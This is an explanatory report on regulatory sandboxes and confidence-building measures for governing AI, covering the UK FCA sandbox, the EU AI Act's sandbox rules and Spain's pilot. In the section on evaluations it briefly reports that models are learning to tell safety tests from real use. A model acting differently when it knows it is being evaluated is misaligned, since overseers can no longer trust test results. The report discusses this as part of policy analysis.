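# Regulatory sandboxes and confidence-building measures for governing advanced AI

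## What regulatory sandboxes and confidence-building measures are

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited trial of a product under a regulator's supervision, on terms that the regulator and the developer agree in advance. The idea comes from financial regulation, where a British authority opened the first sandbox in the mid-2010s. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a notification, a declaration or a hotline, that shows a rival what one is doing and makes misunderstanding less likely. The term entered diplomacy during the Cold War, for steps that kept a military exercise from looking like the start of an invasion. Governments and companies now use or propose both for artificial intelligence.

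A regulatory sandbox is an arrangement between a company and an authority with legal power over it, while a confidence-building measure is an arrangement between rivals with no common authority over them. In both, participants share information in return for some benefit. A developer in a sandbox accepts supervision and lets the regulator see its product and the product's failures. In return, it gets advice on what the law requires, or regulatory relief, which is a temporary promise not to enforce named rules against it or a waiver of those rules. In a confidence-building measure, each side tells the other something it might have preferred to keep private, which makes the other less likely to mistake an accident or a rumour for an attack. Both arrangements therefore depend heavily on whether the receiving side can check what it is told.

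### The life of a sandbox trial

Suppose a firm has built a program that gives personal tax advice, in a country where only a qualified human adviser may do so. The firm cannot lawfully sell the program, and without watching people use it, the regulator cannot easily find out whether the old rule still protects anyone. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, sets out what the firm and the regulator would do next in its guide for regulators, the *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025).

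The regulator first needs a legal basis for relaxing the rule. The clearest is an experimentation clause, a legal provision that allows temporary exemptions. The regulator then issues a call for applications, and the firm explains what is new about its product, who else would benefit and which rule stands in the way. It also submits a draft plan for the test. Sometimes the regulator starts the process instead, because it wants to try out a simpler rule, and has to find participants. The regulator selects firms using published criteria. Our tax firm would be rejected if programs already on the market did the same job.

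The regulator and the firm next write the testing plan, which sets out what the trial will test, how long it will run, and which safeguards and stopping rules apply. In this example, the plan might provide for 500 volunteers with simple tax returns, a human adviser who reads every return before it goes out, and a halt if serious errors exceed an agreed rate. The OECD suggests checking a draft by asking whether the regulator will be able to decide what happens to the product at the end if the test runs exactly as planned. If not, the trial will be little more than a demonstration. The parties normally draw up these plans in strict confidence, which protects trade secrets but makes it hard for outsiders to judge the trial later.

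A legal document makes the plan binding. It sets reporting dates, specifies what happens after an incident, and should let either party end the trial at any time. Trials last from eight or ten weeks to several years, with longer trials for less mature technologies such as self-driving vehicles. During the trial, the firm reports complaints and safety incidents and shares raw data where it can, and the regulator checks in weekly, monthly or as the risk requires. The firm should also collect baseline data before the trial, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the program did better or worse than the human advisers.

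Afterwards, the authority writes an exit report on what the parties did and learned. The report compares the results with the criteria in the testing plan, and records which expected risks occurred and whether the existing rules could accommodate the product. The OECD suggests hiring an independent evaluator for large or complicated trials.

The authority may then prohibit the product, approve it under existing rules, or approve it on condition that the firm changes the product or the government changes the rules. ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, lists another possible outcome, in which the firm amends its experiment and applies again. Taking part does not guarantee a licence, and neither does a successful trial, because in the OECD's usage a test succeeds when it runs as planned. A trial that showed conclusively that the tax program seriously harms people would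 therefore count as a success.

Advocates advertise the last step, a change to the rules, the most, but it happens the least. Sandboxes rarely lead directly to new regulation, and any changes that follow are mostly to guidance and advice. The tax rule would probably stay in place, with a new note on supervised software. Sandboxes also take up staff time, can give participating firms an advantage over competitors, and add rules of their own. The Policy Innovation Lab's *DPI Sandbox Playbook* (2026), a South African guide to sandboxes for digital public infrastructure, therefore recommends them only where ordinary policy tools cannot settle the uncertainty and the decision needs real-world testing.

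### The life of a confidence-building measure

Confidence-building measures address a problem of perception. In *Coming to Terms with Security*, a lexicon of arms control, Tulliu and Schmalberger (2003) trace the problem to the similarity between preparations for attack and for defence. Tanks that gather near a border for an exercise look the same as tanks that gather for an invasion. A neighbour who waits to find out may lose the war, so it feels pressure to strike first, and the two can end up fighting although neither wanted to. *Military confidence building measures*, a page from the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), gives the short-term aim as to "adjust potentially inaccurate perceptions" of military motives.

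Tulliu and Schmalberger sort confidence-building measures into measures for information and communication, measures for observation and inspection, and constraints on what armed forces may do. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas divides them more simply into actions to take and actions to avoid. She notes that states have accepted constraints less often than transparency or cooperation in multilateral negotiations.

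In a typical notification measure, the two sides first agree on a trigger, such as any exercise above a certain number of troops within a certain distance of the border. When one side plans such an exercise, it notifies the other through a named point of contact, a set number of days ahead. If something looks odd, the other side asks for clarification. Some border agreements give it the right to a timely and adequate answer, and UNODA's list of tested measures includes a joint commission to settle disputes over the data. The receiving side may then send observers, announce its own exercises in return, or do nothing, which is often the most valuable response. It may also disbelieve the explanation and call up its reserves. The measure cannot prevent that, but it does give the receiving side some information, so fear is not its only basis for deciding.

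To test whether a measure is workable, Puscas borrows a checklist from a UN expert group on outer space. The group asked who, what, why, when and how about carrying out the measure, and asked the same questions about demonstrating that someone has done so. Demonstration is usually harder. Anyone can test a hotline by picking it up, but a declaration that a laboratory has stopped a certain line of research is harder to check.

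For AI, the natural counterpart is an incident channel, an agreed line of contact for telling another party about a dangerous AI event. The sequence carries over fairly well except for the trigger, because observers can count troops but have no agreed unit for a dangerous AI event. Delegates at a workshop that Puscas describes worried that the lack of a definition of AI would hold measures back. Others replied that states had agreed measures for outer space without defining a space weapon. That precedent is fair but weaker than it sounds, because many of the space measures concern launches and manoeuvres that outsiders can track, while a foreign government may see no sign of a model misbehaving inside a company's data centre.

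### Licensing, certification and arms control

Both instruments have stricter counterparts, and people often assume that a sandbox or a hotline has powers that only the stricter instruments have. Each instrument differs from its counterparts in whom it binds, who checks compliance, and the consequences of a breach.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
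| Licensing | Everyone who wants to carry on the activity | The licensing authority | A fine, or suspension or loss of the licence |
| Certification | Makers who need or want the certificate | An approved outside body, or the maker itself where the law allows | Loss of the certificate, and sometimes of the right to sell |
| Regulatory sandbox | Firms that chose to join, and the regulator as far as its promise goes | The regulator, largely with the firm's own data | The trial can end, and with it the regulatory relief |
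| Arms control treaty | States that have ratified it | The other parties, or an international inspectorate | A formal dispute, sanctions or the treaty's collapse |
| Confidence-building measure | Whoever volunteered, as a political commitment | The other side, sometimes with only a declaration to go on | Protest and lost trust |

Confusing sandboxes with certification does the most practical harm. Many products must pass a conformity assessment, in which the maker shows before sale that the product meets legal requirements, and a sandbox trial does not replace it. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) maps how such trials could run under European Union law and stresses that the sandbox issues no binding certificate. A firm can, however, use the exit report as supporting evidence in its later conformity assessment. The firm also remains liable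 for the system during real-world testing.

Confidence-building measures are less clearly distinct from arms control. Tulliu and Schmalberger class them as a form of arms control that addresses what each side believes about the other, while other forms limit what each side has. They are not convinced by the common view that rivals will accept such measures more readily because these leave sensitive military interests alone, and think the question can only be settled by looking at the particular conflict.

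Abandoning a voluntary measure can still have consequences. Puscas notes that when states abruptly stopped long-standing reporting, others reacted sternly, as though an obligation had been broken. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), a report on the deliberations of the Secretary-General's disarmament advisers, found that measures tend to lose participants when they stand alone. Measures linked to a larger agreement fade when that agreement collapses.

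### Frontier models, evaluations and verification

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "General-purpose" means the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about virology, so no single regulator's field covers it. A model can also stop being a frontier model without changing, because a better one has come out.

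An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might give a model a hundred programs with known security holes and count how many it breaks into, or offer it an easy way to cheat on a task and see what it does. New capabilities often come to light only in testing after training, according to Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley research group. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks an ability or that the test failed to reveal it. A newer problem is that models are learning to tell safety evaluations from real use, which makes the results less reliable, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of the scientific review of the same name.

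Verification means checking a claim with evidence that does not depend on the word of whoever made it. A company that publishes its own evaluation results has only made a claim. An outside institute that runs its own tests on the model comes closer to verification, though it may still rely on the company's word that the model it tested is the one customers use.

Engineers use "sandbox" to mean an isolated computer system in which they can run a program without letting it affect anything outside. Calling this a "test environment" avoids confusion. Buscemi and colleagues distinguish the two by the authority's role. A test environment supports technical work and needs no regulator, whereas a regulatory sandbox puts the developer in direct contact with the authority that interprets the law. A regulatory sandbox trial may use a test environment, consist entirely of meetings and document reviews,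 or put the product in front of real customers. The risks also differ, since a leaky test environment can let software out onto the internet, while a badly designed regulatory sandbox can leave a customer with a loss when the relevant rule has been suspended.

In the scheme that Buscemi and colleagues propose, the authority inspects a developer's procedures and paperwork, while technical experts, usually external, test the system itself. Those experts will often come from a technical organisation, a body whose authority rests on expertise, such as a testing institute, standards body, auditor or incident-response team.

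### Why AI attracts both instruments

One reason to use these tools is that legislatures need years to write a statute, while AI developers release new models within months. *Regulatory sandboxes can facilitate experimentation in artificial intelligence*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, presents controlled experiments as a way to keep policy flexible without giving up safety or legal certainty. Shoker and colleagues make a similar case for confidence-building measures. Fewer parties need to negotiate, no state stakes its full national credibility on a treaty, and the parties can start small and add detail as the technology develops. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that the parties can also abandon these measures more easily. The United Nations advisers expect measures for emerging technologies to stay incremental and non-binding in the near term, and want them to complement existing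 frameworks rather than replace them.

Shoker and colleagues add an argument specific to AI. Research that makes models safer is partly separate from research that makes them more capable, so rivals could share their safety research and keep the rest to themselves. Much safety work can be separated this way, but not all of it. For example, a competitor could use an evaluation that measures hacking skill as a target for training its own models.

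The other reason is that private companies build most of the leading models, hold the test results, and employ many of the people who understand them. A sandbox lets a regulator examine a system that it could not have built and might otherwise see only after release. Confidence-building measures need more adjustment, because diplomats designed them for governments that command their own armies. Shoker and colleagues conclude that many measures for AI must involve more than states, and that AI companies could carry out some of them themselves. The United Nations advisers likewise want better ways of building trust between states and private actors, along with incentives for companies to take part. For example, a government cannot use an incident channel to warn a rival about an accident if the company responsible has not reported it to the government.

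## The UK financial sandbox, where the model began

The first regulatory sandbox was an attempt to give financial products something like a clinical trial. *FinTech Futures*, a March 2015 review led by Mark Walport, the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser, drew the comparison with medicine. In a clinical trial, the maker of a promising but unproven treatment tries it on real patients, with ethical approval and an agreed protocol, while a regulator watches. Walport recommended that financial regulators let firms pilot new services on real customers in much the same way, under a provisional licence, and called these arrangements "sandboxes".

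The Treasury asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, whether the idea was feasible. The FCA published its plan that November as *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) and took its first applications in June 2016. It was wary of copying the clinical trial too closely. If firms could test only on volunteers who had given informed consent, cautious people would stay away, and those who took part might behave differently because they knew about the test. Inexperienced customers might not understand which rights they were giving up. The FCA therefore chose to agree safeguards with each firm separately. It did not rule out testing on customers without their knowledge, if the safeguards were strong enough.

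### What a firm needs, and what it gets

The FCA judges applications on five criteria. The product must fall within financial services, be genuinely new, promise an identifiable benefit to consumers and be ready for testing, and the firm must need the sandbox's support. *Regulatory Sandbox*, the FCA's current guidance for applicants, describes tests as typically small and short. There is no standard number of customers, so each testing plan sets its own cap. Every firm also needs an exit plan so that it can close the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. At first the FCA admitted firms in batches, with six months for testing, but since 2021 it has taken applications all year round.

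In the early years, the FCA used restricted authorisation more than any other tool. A firm without a licence gets one that covers only the test, with entry requirements scaled down to match. If the test goes well, the firm applies to have the restrictions lifted rather than starting again.

Firms that already have a licence mostly worry that the FCA will punish them later for something they tried in good faith. The FCA can give these firms individual guidance on how it would interpret a rule in their particular test, and it will not act against a firm that follows the guidance. It can also waive or modify one of its own rules if the rule would be unduly burdensome or would fail to serve its purpose, provided that doing so would not harm the FCA's objectives. It cannot waive national or international law. Where neither guidance nor a waiver will do, it can issue a "no enforcement action" letter,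 which promises not to discipline the firm over the test while the test lasts.

Most early participants got a more limited licence and someone at the regulator to talk to, which is much less than the popular picture of a space where the rules are switched off. Under the 2015 plan, the FCA would issue a no-enforcement letter only when it was reasonably satisfied that the test did not breach its requirements, so the letter would give a firm reassurance more than permission.

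The safeguards did more to shape the tests. One firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its value, interest-free. The FCA made the firm hold extra capital in case the houses did not sell. Another firm sent customers automated financial advice as soon as they filled in a form, but told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that a human adviser had checked it. When firms used digital currencies to send money abroad, the FCA often required them to guarantee a full refund of any money lost in transit.

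### What became of the firms

The FCA reviewed the sandbox's first year in its own *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). Across the first two cohorts, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 had tested or were testing. Three quarters of the first cohort completed their tests. Of those, around 90% were moving towards a wider launch and at least 40% had received investment during or after the test. About a third of the firms that tested had changed their business model significantly.

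These numbers are small. According to the FCA's later figures, the first cohort had 24 firms, which would mean 18 completed tests and seven or eight firms with new investment. There was also no comparison group. The FCA had picked firms that looked innovative and ready, and some of those would have launched and raised money without help. The FCA listed its results as "indicators of success" but conceded that it was too early for robust conclusions about competition.

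The report is more useful on the problems firms faced. Nine accepted firms never ran a test, some because they could not find a partner. Banks refused accounts to other firms, especially those working with digital currencies. Would-be insurers often could not meet the minimum requirements for a licence, even for a small trial. A sandbox can relax only the rules its own regulator controls, and many of these firms faced obstacles outside those rules.

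A better test came from economists at the Bank for International Settlements and a French university. In *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) examined whether entering the sandbox helped firms raise capital. Of the 118 firms in the first five cohorts, they found 106 in PitchBook, a commercial database of investment deals. They removed large companies and firms with missing data, then followed the remaining 56 quarter by quarter from 2014 to mid-2019.

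Their main comparison stays inside the sandbox. Firms entered at different dates, so in any quarter some had joined and others were still to join. Without its control variables, the model is

$$\log(1+\text{capital}_{f,t}) = \beta \cdot \text{entered}_{f,t} + \theta_f + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{f,t}$$

where *f* is a firm and *t* a quarter. The variable "entered" switches from 0 to 1 when the firm joins. The term θ absorbs whatever is constant about a firm, such as a talented founder, and τ absorbs whatever affects all firms in a quarter, such as an investment boom. That leaves β as the change in fundraising that goes with entry. It came out at about 15%, which the economists equate to some $700,000 at the average deal size. The chance of raising any capital in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points from an average of 6.1%, or by about half.

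The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the 15% estimate. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The formula therefore adds 1 before taking the logarithm, which makes the size of β depend partly on the units of the data. The two headline results are also hard to reconcile, since a firm that is 50% more likely to raise money, in deals of the same size, would raise 50% more on average, not 15%. Cornelli and colleagues reran the analysis with methods designed for data with many zeros and still found a positive effect.

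### Did the FCA just pick better firms?

Cornelli and colleagues accept that selection into the sandbox is not random. They address this mainly by including only firms that eventually entered in their first comparison, so the FCA's preference for better firms cannot explain differences between early and late entrants. Entry dates were also largely unrelated to a firm's age, whether it already had revenue, and most other traits they could observe. Before entry, early entrants had not been raising more money than later ones.

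They then compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 that never entered. They drew the 158 from a random sample of about 1,400 financial technology companies, matching them to the sandbox firms by age, industry, location, business status and the sex of the chief executive. The effect was again about 15%.

This answers the crude version of the objection, but timing is harder to rule out as an explanation. The FCA admits firms when they are ready to test, which is roughly when start-ups seek funding. A firm that applied because it was about to launch would show no unusual fundraising beforehand and a jump afterwards, even without the sandbox. Matching firms by age and industry does not fix this. Comparing firms that narrowly got in with firms that narrowly missed would be more convincing, but the FCA names only the firms it accepts.

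Being selected for the sandbox may itself have helped firms raise money. Fundraising rose in the first quarter after entry, when a six-month test was at most half finished, and the increase faded after about two years. Cornelli and colleagues take the quick rise to mean that admission works as a certificate of quality. Consistent with this, the gains were largest for small and young firms and in deals with venture capitalists, and money came increasingly from foreign and first-time investors, who know least about a firm. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests that the FCA's advice also had some value. But if investors are responding to the FCA's choice of firms, the study offers little evidence that the tests themselves taught anyone much.

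The journal version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), adds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and took out substantially more patents than comparable firms.

### Cost, promotion and consumers

Few firms get this help. In 2026 the FCA (2026) released its yearly counts in answer to a freedom-of-information request. It accepted about a third of the 501 applications to the first seven cohorts. After the cohorts ended it became far choosier, or at least slower, and recorded six acceptances from 128 applications up to the end of 2023. In the year to March 2026 it accepted 14 out of 142, though some cases may still have been pending. That makes a little over 200 acceptances in a decade. Each one takes up a case officer and a set of requirements written for a single firm, work that the FCA's own plan described as resource-intensive. Firms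 pay as well. Most participants in a survey by Deloitte and the trade body Innovate Finance found getting authorised daunting, as Finextra reported in *Want to join the FCA sandbox?*

The FCA replies that lessons from the tests reach firms that never took part, through its supervision and policymaking. That may be true, but nobody has measured it. Simply admitting more firms would create a different problem. Responsible AI UK, a research programme, cites a warning by Kwok and Taeihagh (2025) that lenient entry and weak oversight let private firms exploit a sandbox, until the burden on the regulator outweighs the benefits.

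Other critics object to the role a sandbox gives the regulator. Cornelli and colleagues cite the American law professor Hilary Allen among the academics who dispute the purpose of sandboxes. Allen worries that regulators competing to attract innovative firms will go easy on the protections they are meant to enforce. Cornelli and colleagues also cite a *Financial Times* article that called the approach harmful to consumers and unfair to start-ups left outside. By contrast, Hester Peirce, a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, feared that a regulator hosting a sandbox would become a gatekeeper and slow innovation.

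The FCA can fairly reject the criticism that it went easy on sandbox firms, because it conceded little to them. Customers kept their legal claims and, where the product qualified, access to the financial ombudsman and the compensation scheme. The criticism that the sandbox promotes firms is harder to dismiss. The funding study found that admission works as an endorsement, whether or not the FCA intends it, and the FCA counted participants' fundraising as one of its own successes. A regulator in that position has some reason to avoid finding out that a firm it admitted is bad.

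Evidence on consumers might settle the matter, but there is hardly any. The FCA reported that every test followed its standard safeguards, but it gave no count of complaints or losses. Cornelli and colleagues said that too little time had passed to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability. The FCA's 2017 review mentions one trial with a control group, in which customers of a large firm who used a savings tool saved significantly more than comparable customers without it. Walport had proposed borrowing from clinical trials, which use control groups to show whether a treatment works.

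Even so, more than 50 countries had set up their own financial sandboxes by 2024, and lawmakers in the European Union and Utah have since adapted the idea for AI.

### The FCA turns to AI

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* now invites applications that involve AI, and two newer programmes are only for AI. The earlier-stage one, the *Supercharged Sandbox*, is mostly a test environment despite its name. Firms get synthetic financial data, expert mentors and a secure cloud system with powerful chips. In 2015 the FCA proposed a similar "virtual sandbox", in which no real customer could be harmed, but thought that industry should build it.

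The first cohort ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and included 22 firms from 132 applicants. For the second, the FCA chose 21 organisations from 199 applications. They started on 13 July 2026 and keep their access until 31 December. Their projects include fraud detection, payments made by AI agents and financial services for vulnerable people. The chipmaker NVIDIA supports the programme, and Anthropic provides its Claude models. Participants are therefore testing products built with frontier models, but Anthropic takes part as a supplier and is not itself being tested. The FCA states that taking part implies no approval or endorsement, though investors in the original sandbox seem to have discounted that disclaimer.

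AI Live Testing is for firms closer to putting a system into use. The second cohort includes Barclays, Lloyds Banking Group, UBS and the credit-reference company Experian, according to Digital Watch's *UK regulator selects firms for second cohort of AI testing programme* (2026). They are working on credit scoring, money-laundering detection, investment support and payments by AI agents. Testing began in April 2026 and runs until the end of the year, according to Financial IT's *FCA Announces Second Cohort for AI Live Testing* (2026). The FCA has promised a report on good and poor practice before then and an evaluation of the cohort in 2027.

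The government wants to take the model beyond finance. In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology proposed a sandbox for the whole economy in *AI Growth Lab*, a call for evidence. The lab would make "targeted regulatory modifications" for AI products that current rules hold back. A more modest version opened for legal services on 8 June 2026. Three legal regulators and the data-protection authority jointly advise firms on the existing rules but do not relax them, according to the launch notice, *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*. Legal Futures' *Legal services lead way as government's first AI Growth Lab* reported that the government planned to add other sectors later in 2026.

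The power to relax rules would come from the Regulating for Growth Bill, which the government announced in May 2026. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) explains that the Bill would create sandboxing powers across the economy, including for AI, and that the government has no dedicated AI bill. The Bill would also give leading regulators a statutory mandate to prioritise growth without undermining their core functions, according to City AM's *Ministers to be handed 'statutory powers' to steer regulator's growth agenda*. The government's examples include the Health and Safety Executive, which would have a legal duty to promote growth alongside its job of keeping people safe at work.

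## The European Union's AI sandboxes and Spain's first trial

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires every member state to run at least one regulatory sandbox. The FCA created its sandbox because old financial rules fitted new products badly. The AI Act's rules are new, and its sandboxes exist mainly to help developers work out how to follow them. The authority running a sandbox therefore has less to offer than the FCA had. It can give advice and refrain from fining a participant, but it cannot waive the Act's requirements.

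The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that filters job applicants or rates borrowers. Before selling one, the provider (the Act's term for the developer) must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, arrange human oversight, document how the system works and put it through a conformity assessment. Some of these duties protect health and safety, as ordinary product law does, and others protect fundamental rights such as freedom from discrimination. A small company may know how to test its hiring tool for crashes but not know how much bias the law allows.

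### Getting in and getting out

Under Article 57, each country's sandbox must be operational by 2 August 2027. Countries may share a sandbox and add others for a region or sector. Article 58 leaves the details to the European Commission, which adopted them on 10 November 2026 as Implementing Regulation 2026/2487. A Norwegian record of EU legislation, Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), reproduces the regulation's recitals, in which the Commission gives its reasons.

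Any current or prospective provider of an AI system may apply. The system must not yet be on the market, or must have changed substantially since its release, according to a Greek news report, newmoney's *ΕΕ*. The authority then considers how novel the system is, what legal or practical problem it raises, how it would serve the public and how much regulators would learn that could help others in the sector. A new use of an old technique can count as novel. Small firms get priority and pay nothing unless the trial involves exceptional costs, while larger firms may have to cover the authority's actual costs. Rejected applicants can appeal.

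The authority and the provider then agree on a testing plan, which the Act calls a sandbox plan. It sets out the objectives, the safeguards, and the support that the authority and any other bodies will give. If the trial involves real users, the plan now covers that part too. The authority can suspend a test that poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and can stop it permanently if nobody finds a way to reduce the risk. In either case, it must inform the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

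At the end, the authority provides written proof of the activities completed and an exit report on the results and lessons. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, may read the report only if the provider agrees. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the report becomes public only if the provider and the authority both explicitly agree. A provider whose trial went badly can therefore keep most of the details from other regulators and its customers.

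### Fines, damages and personal data

The only firm legal protection for participants is against fines. If a participant keeps to the testing plan and the agreed terms, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority may fine it for breaching the AI Act. The text of Article 57, as Mishcon de Reya reproduce it, extends this protection to other laws, but only where the authority responsible for the other law actively supervised the system and gave guidance on compliance. A consumer authority that took no part in the trial could therefore still fine the participant under consumer law.

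The Act's duties probably still apply during the trial. The Dublin law professor Deirdre Ahern takes this view in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), the most thorough study of the design so far. She points out that protection from fines makes sense only if there are duties to breach. By contrast, Buscemi and colleagues write that authorities may sometimes grant temporary exemptions, for example from logging or documentation duties. Ahern's reading fits Article 57 better. Apart from the protection from fines, the article's nearest thing to regulatory relief is an instruction to authorities to use their existing discretion to support innovation.

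Participants also remain liable for damage. Someone harmed during a trial can sue the provider under national or EU law, even if the provider followed its plan exactly. Ahern thinks asking test subjects for informed consent is sensible but does not solve the problem. She suggests requiring participants to carry insurance that covers injured third parties, much as Britain did for self-driving cars.

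Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only to develop systems that serve a substantial public interest in fields such as health, energy or public administration. They may do so only if anonymous or synthetic data would not suffice, and they must keep the personal data in an isolated test environment and delete it afterwards. A hospital's triage system might qualify, but a lender's credit model probably would not. Ahern thinks the conditions may be too burdensome to attract the firms they were written for.

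### Testing on real people without a sandbox

Providers can also test AI systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. In its 2024 form, Article 60 allowed this for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit. The provider submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved where national law permits. The test can last up to six months and be extended once by the same length. Test subjects must normally give informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

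The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, extended this route to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), member states may permit such tests for another group of products, which includes aircraft, if they first write a framework for the tests and notify the Commission.

Ahern expects well-resourced companies to like this option because they can test on real users without a regulator closely inspecting their systems. That would leave the sandbox to firms that want the regulator's help, which may be fine, but authorities would see less of the largest providers' work.

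### Why the exit report is not a certificate

If a provider follows harmonised standards, the technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, the Act presumes that its system meets the matching requirements unless someone shows otherwise. Completing a sandbox trial does not create this "presumption of conformity", and according to the Commission's recitals, neither taking part nor leaving counts as approval to sell. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (the outside organisations that carry out some conformity assessments) must take the exit report "positively" into account and speed up their work "to a reasonable extent", but they do not have to accept any particular test result.

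The Act requires notified bodies to be independent, and a sandbox authority that had spent months coaching a provider would be judging its own advice if it then certified the product. Ahern also cites a worry from financial sandboxes that participation gives customers a false sense of safety. British investors seem to have taken admission to the FCA's sandbox as a similar assurance.

The drawback is that a provider may test its system under supervision and then have to repeat much of the work with a notified body. Ahern cites Novelli and colleagues, who argue that a presumption of conformity would help make assessments faster in practice. Luxembourg plans a compromise in which its sandbox will offer an "assurance of compliance" and leave certification to the notified bodies, though it is unclear what effect such an assurance would have if a notified body disagreed.

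The Commission defends the design mainly by appealing to legal certainty. In its recitals, it says sandboxes should focus on questions where unclear law holds providers back, help small firms reach the market and show authorities how the technology works. It also wants lessons to spread beyond the participants. On that view, a sandbox that settles a hard legal question for one hiring tool helps every company with a similar tool, whether or not the first tool reaches the market sooner.

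### Spain's twelve systems

Spain was the first country to try this, and began before the Act existed. It planned a pilot with the Commission in 2022 and gave it a legal basis in Royal Decree 817/2023. A government resolution of 20 December 2024 set the detailed rules and called for applications. The call closed on 30 January 2025 with 44 applications. The organisers selected 12 high-risk systems, and testing began on 3 April 2025.

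Innovation and technical complexity made up 20% of an applicant's score. The organisers also wanted a spread of sectors, so that the authorities would learn about more than one kind of system. Ahern describes the result:

| Area | Systems selected |
|---|---|
| Essential services | A credit-rating and solvency tool; a system that transcribes emergency communications |
| Biometrics | Digital age verification; facial recognition |
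| Employment | A tool that checks candidates against job requirements; a tool that matches freelancers with projects |
| Critical infrastructure | Early warnings of incidents in crowds; cybersecurity for data flows in electricity distribution |
| Machinery and health products | Four systems, including an automated telephone service that monitors patients |

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has a built-in sandbox, and the national data protection agency and the medicines regulator also take part in the trial. Their participation matters for the developer of a product like the telephone service, which handles health data and may count as a medical device. The developer could face three sets of rules, and Article 57 protects the developer from fines only under laws whose authorities are actively involved.

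Participants had to apply the Act's high-risk requirements to a real system, and the organisers planned to turn that work into technical guides for everyone else. For the recruitment tool, the requirements would mean examining the training data for bias, deciding when a human must review a rejection, and writing documentation that an assessor could follow. AESIA drew on the trial for its guidelines on complying with the Act, which it published in December 2025 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Spain also planned a report on good practice from the first group's results.

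The guidelines are the trial's clearest achievement, because companies that never applied can also use them. Spain promised participants permanent confidentiality for their trade secrets, business plans and the data they supplied. This was probably necessary to get them to take part, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check how well the tests support a given recommendation, such as one on facial recognition.

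The trial also could not show whether the Act's main incentives work, because they cannot be tested until the high-risk duties take effect. During the trial, participants had few fines to fear under the Act, and no notified body had to decide how much an exit report should speed up a mandatory assessment.

### Ahern's three worries

Ahern doubts that authorities have the capacity for this work. Financial sandboxes already take a lot of staff time, and an AI sandbox needs people who understand machine learning, product safety and fundamental rights and can work with several other regulators. If the staff cannot follow the technical side, participants will stop trusting their advice.

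Her count of national preparations supports the concern. In August 2025, a year before the original deadline, only Spain had a working sandbox. Lithuania, Latvia, Poland, Croatia and Finland were building theirs, while Hungary, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Czechia had declared firm intentions. Sixteen countries, including France and Germany, had no detailed public plans. The total is 26 rather than 27 because Greece is missing from the lists. The Parliament's researchers gave the same figures in April 2026, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). These figures appear to be the latest available for the whole Union. They probably understate preparations somewhat, since some of the 16 may have been planning privately while they waited for guidance from Brussels.

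Ahern suggests that experience with financial sandboxes helped some countries move early on AI sandboxes. Seven of the nine countries that were building or had announced an AI sandbox already had a financial one, compared with eight of the 16 countries without plans for an AI sandbox. But she counts Estonia and Sweden among the eight that had no financial sandbox, although both appear in her list of financial sandboxes. The corrected figure is ten of 16, and its difference from seven of nine is too small to mean much.

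Her second concern is coordination. If the Finnish and Polish authorities interpret the same duty differently, developers will choose the easier sandbox, and the single rulebook will start to split into national versions. A sandbox could also give advice that a later technical standard contradicts. Czechia has put its national standards agency in charge of its sandbox, which might reduce that risk.

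The third worry is that developers will stay away. A provider has to show regulators its algorithms, and perhaps its failures, in return for advice and an exit report. It could instead take simple questions to the AI Act Service Desk, pay a private testing company or rely on its lawyers. Once harmonised standards are ready, providers that follow them will get a presumption of conformity, which the sandbox cannot provide. Small firms may find the standards hard to apply without help, so Ahern expects the sandbox to appeal more to them than to large companies.

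Spain's 44 applications show that some developers want supervised help even without a certificate at the end, which counts against the most pessimistic version of this worry. They are weak evidence of demand across Europe, because Spain had the only such sandbox and was offering its first places. Places could be harder to fill with 27 sandboxes competing for the same kind of applicant.

### How the law stands now

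National sandboxes originally had to open by 2 August 2026, the day many high-risk duties were due to start, so a provider could have entered a new sandbox just when it needed to have finished. The Omnibus moved the sandbox deadline to August 2027 and postponed the duties. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. If a sandbox opens on the last permitted day, providers of stand-alone systems will have only four months in it before the duties apply. Sandboxes that open early will be far more useful to developers, and the Commission's recitals encourage pilots even before a government has formally designated its authorities.

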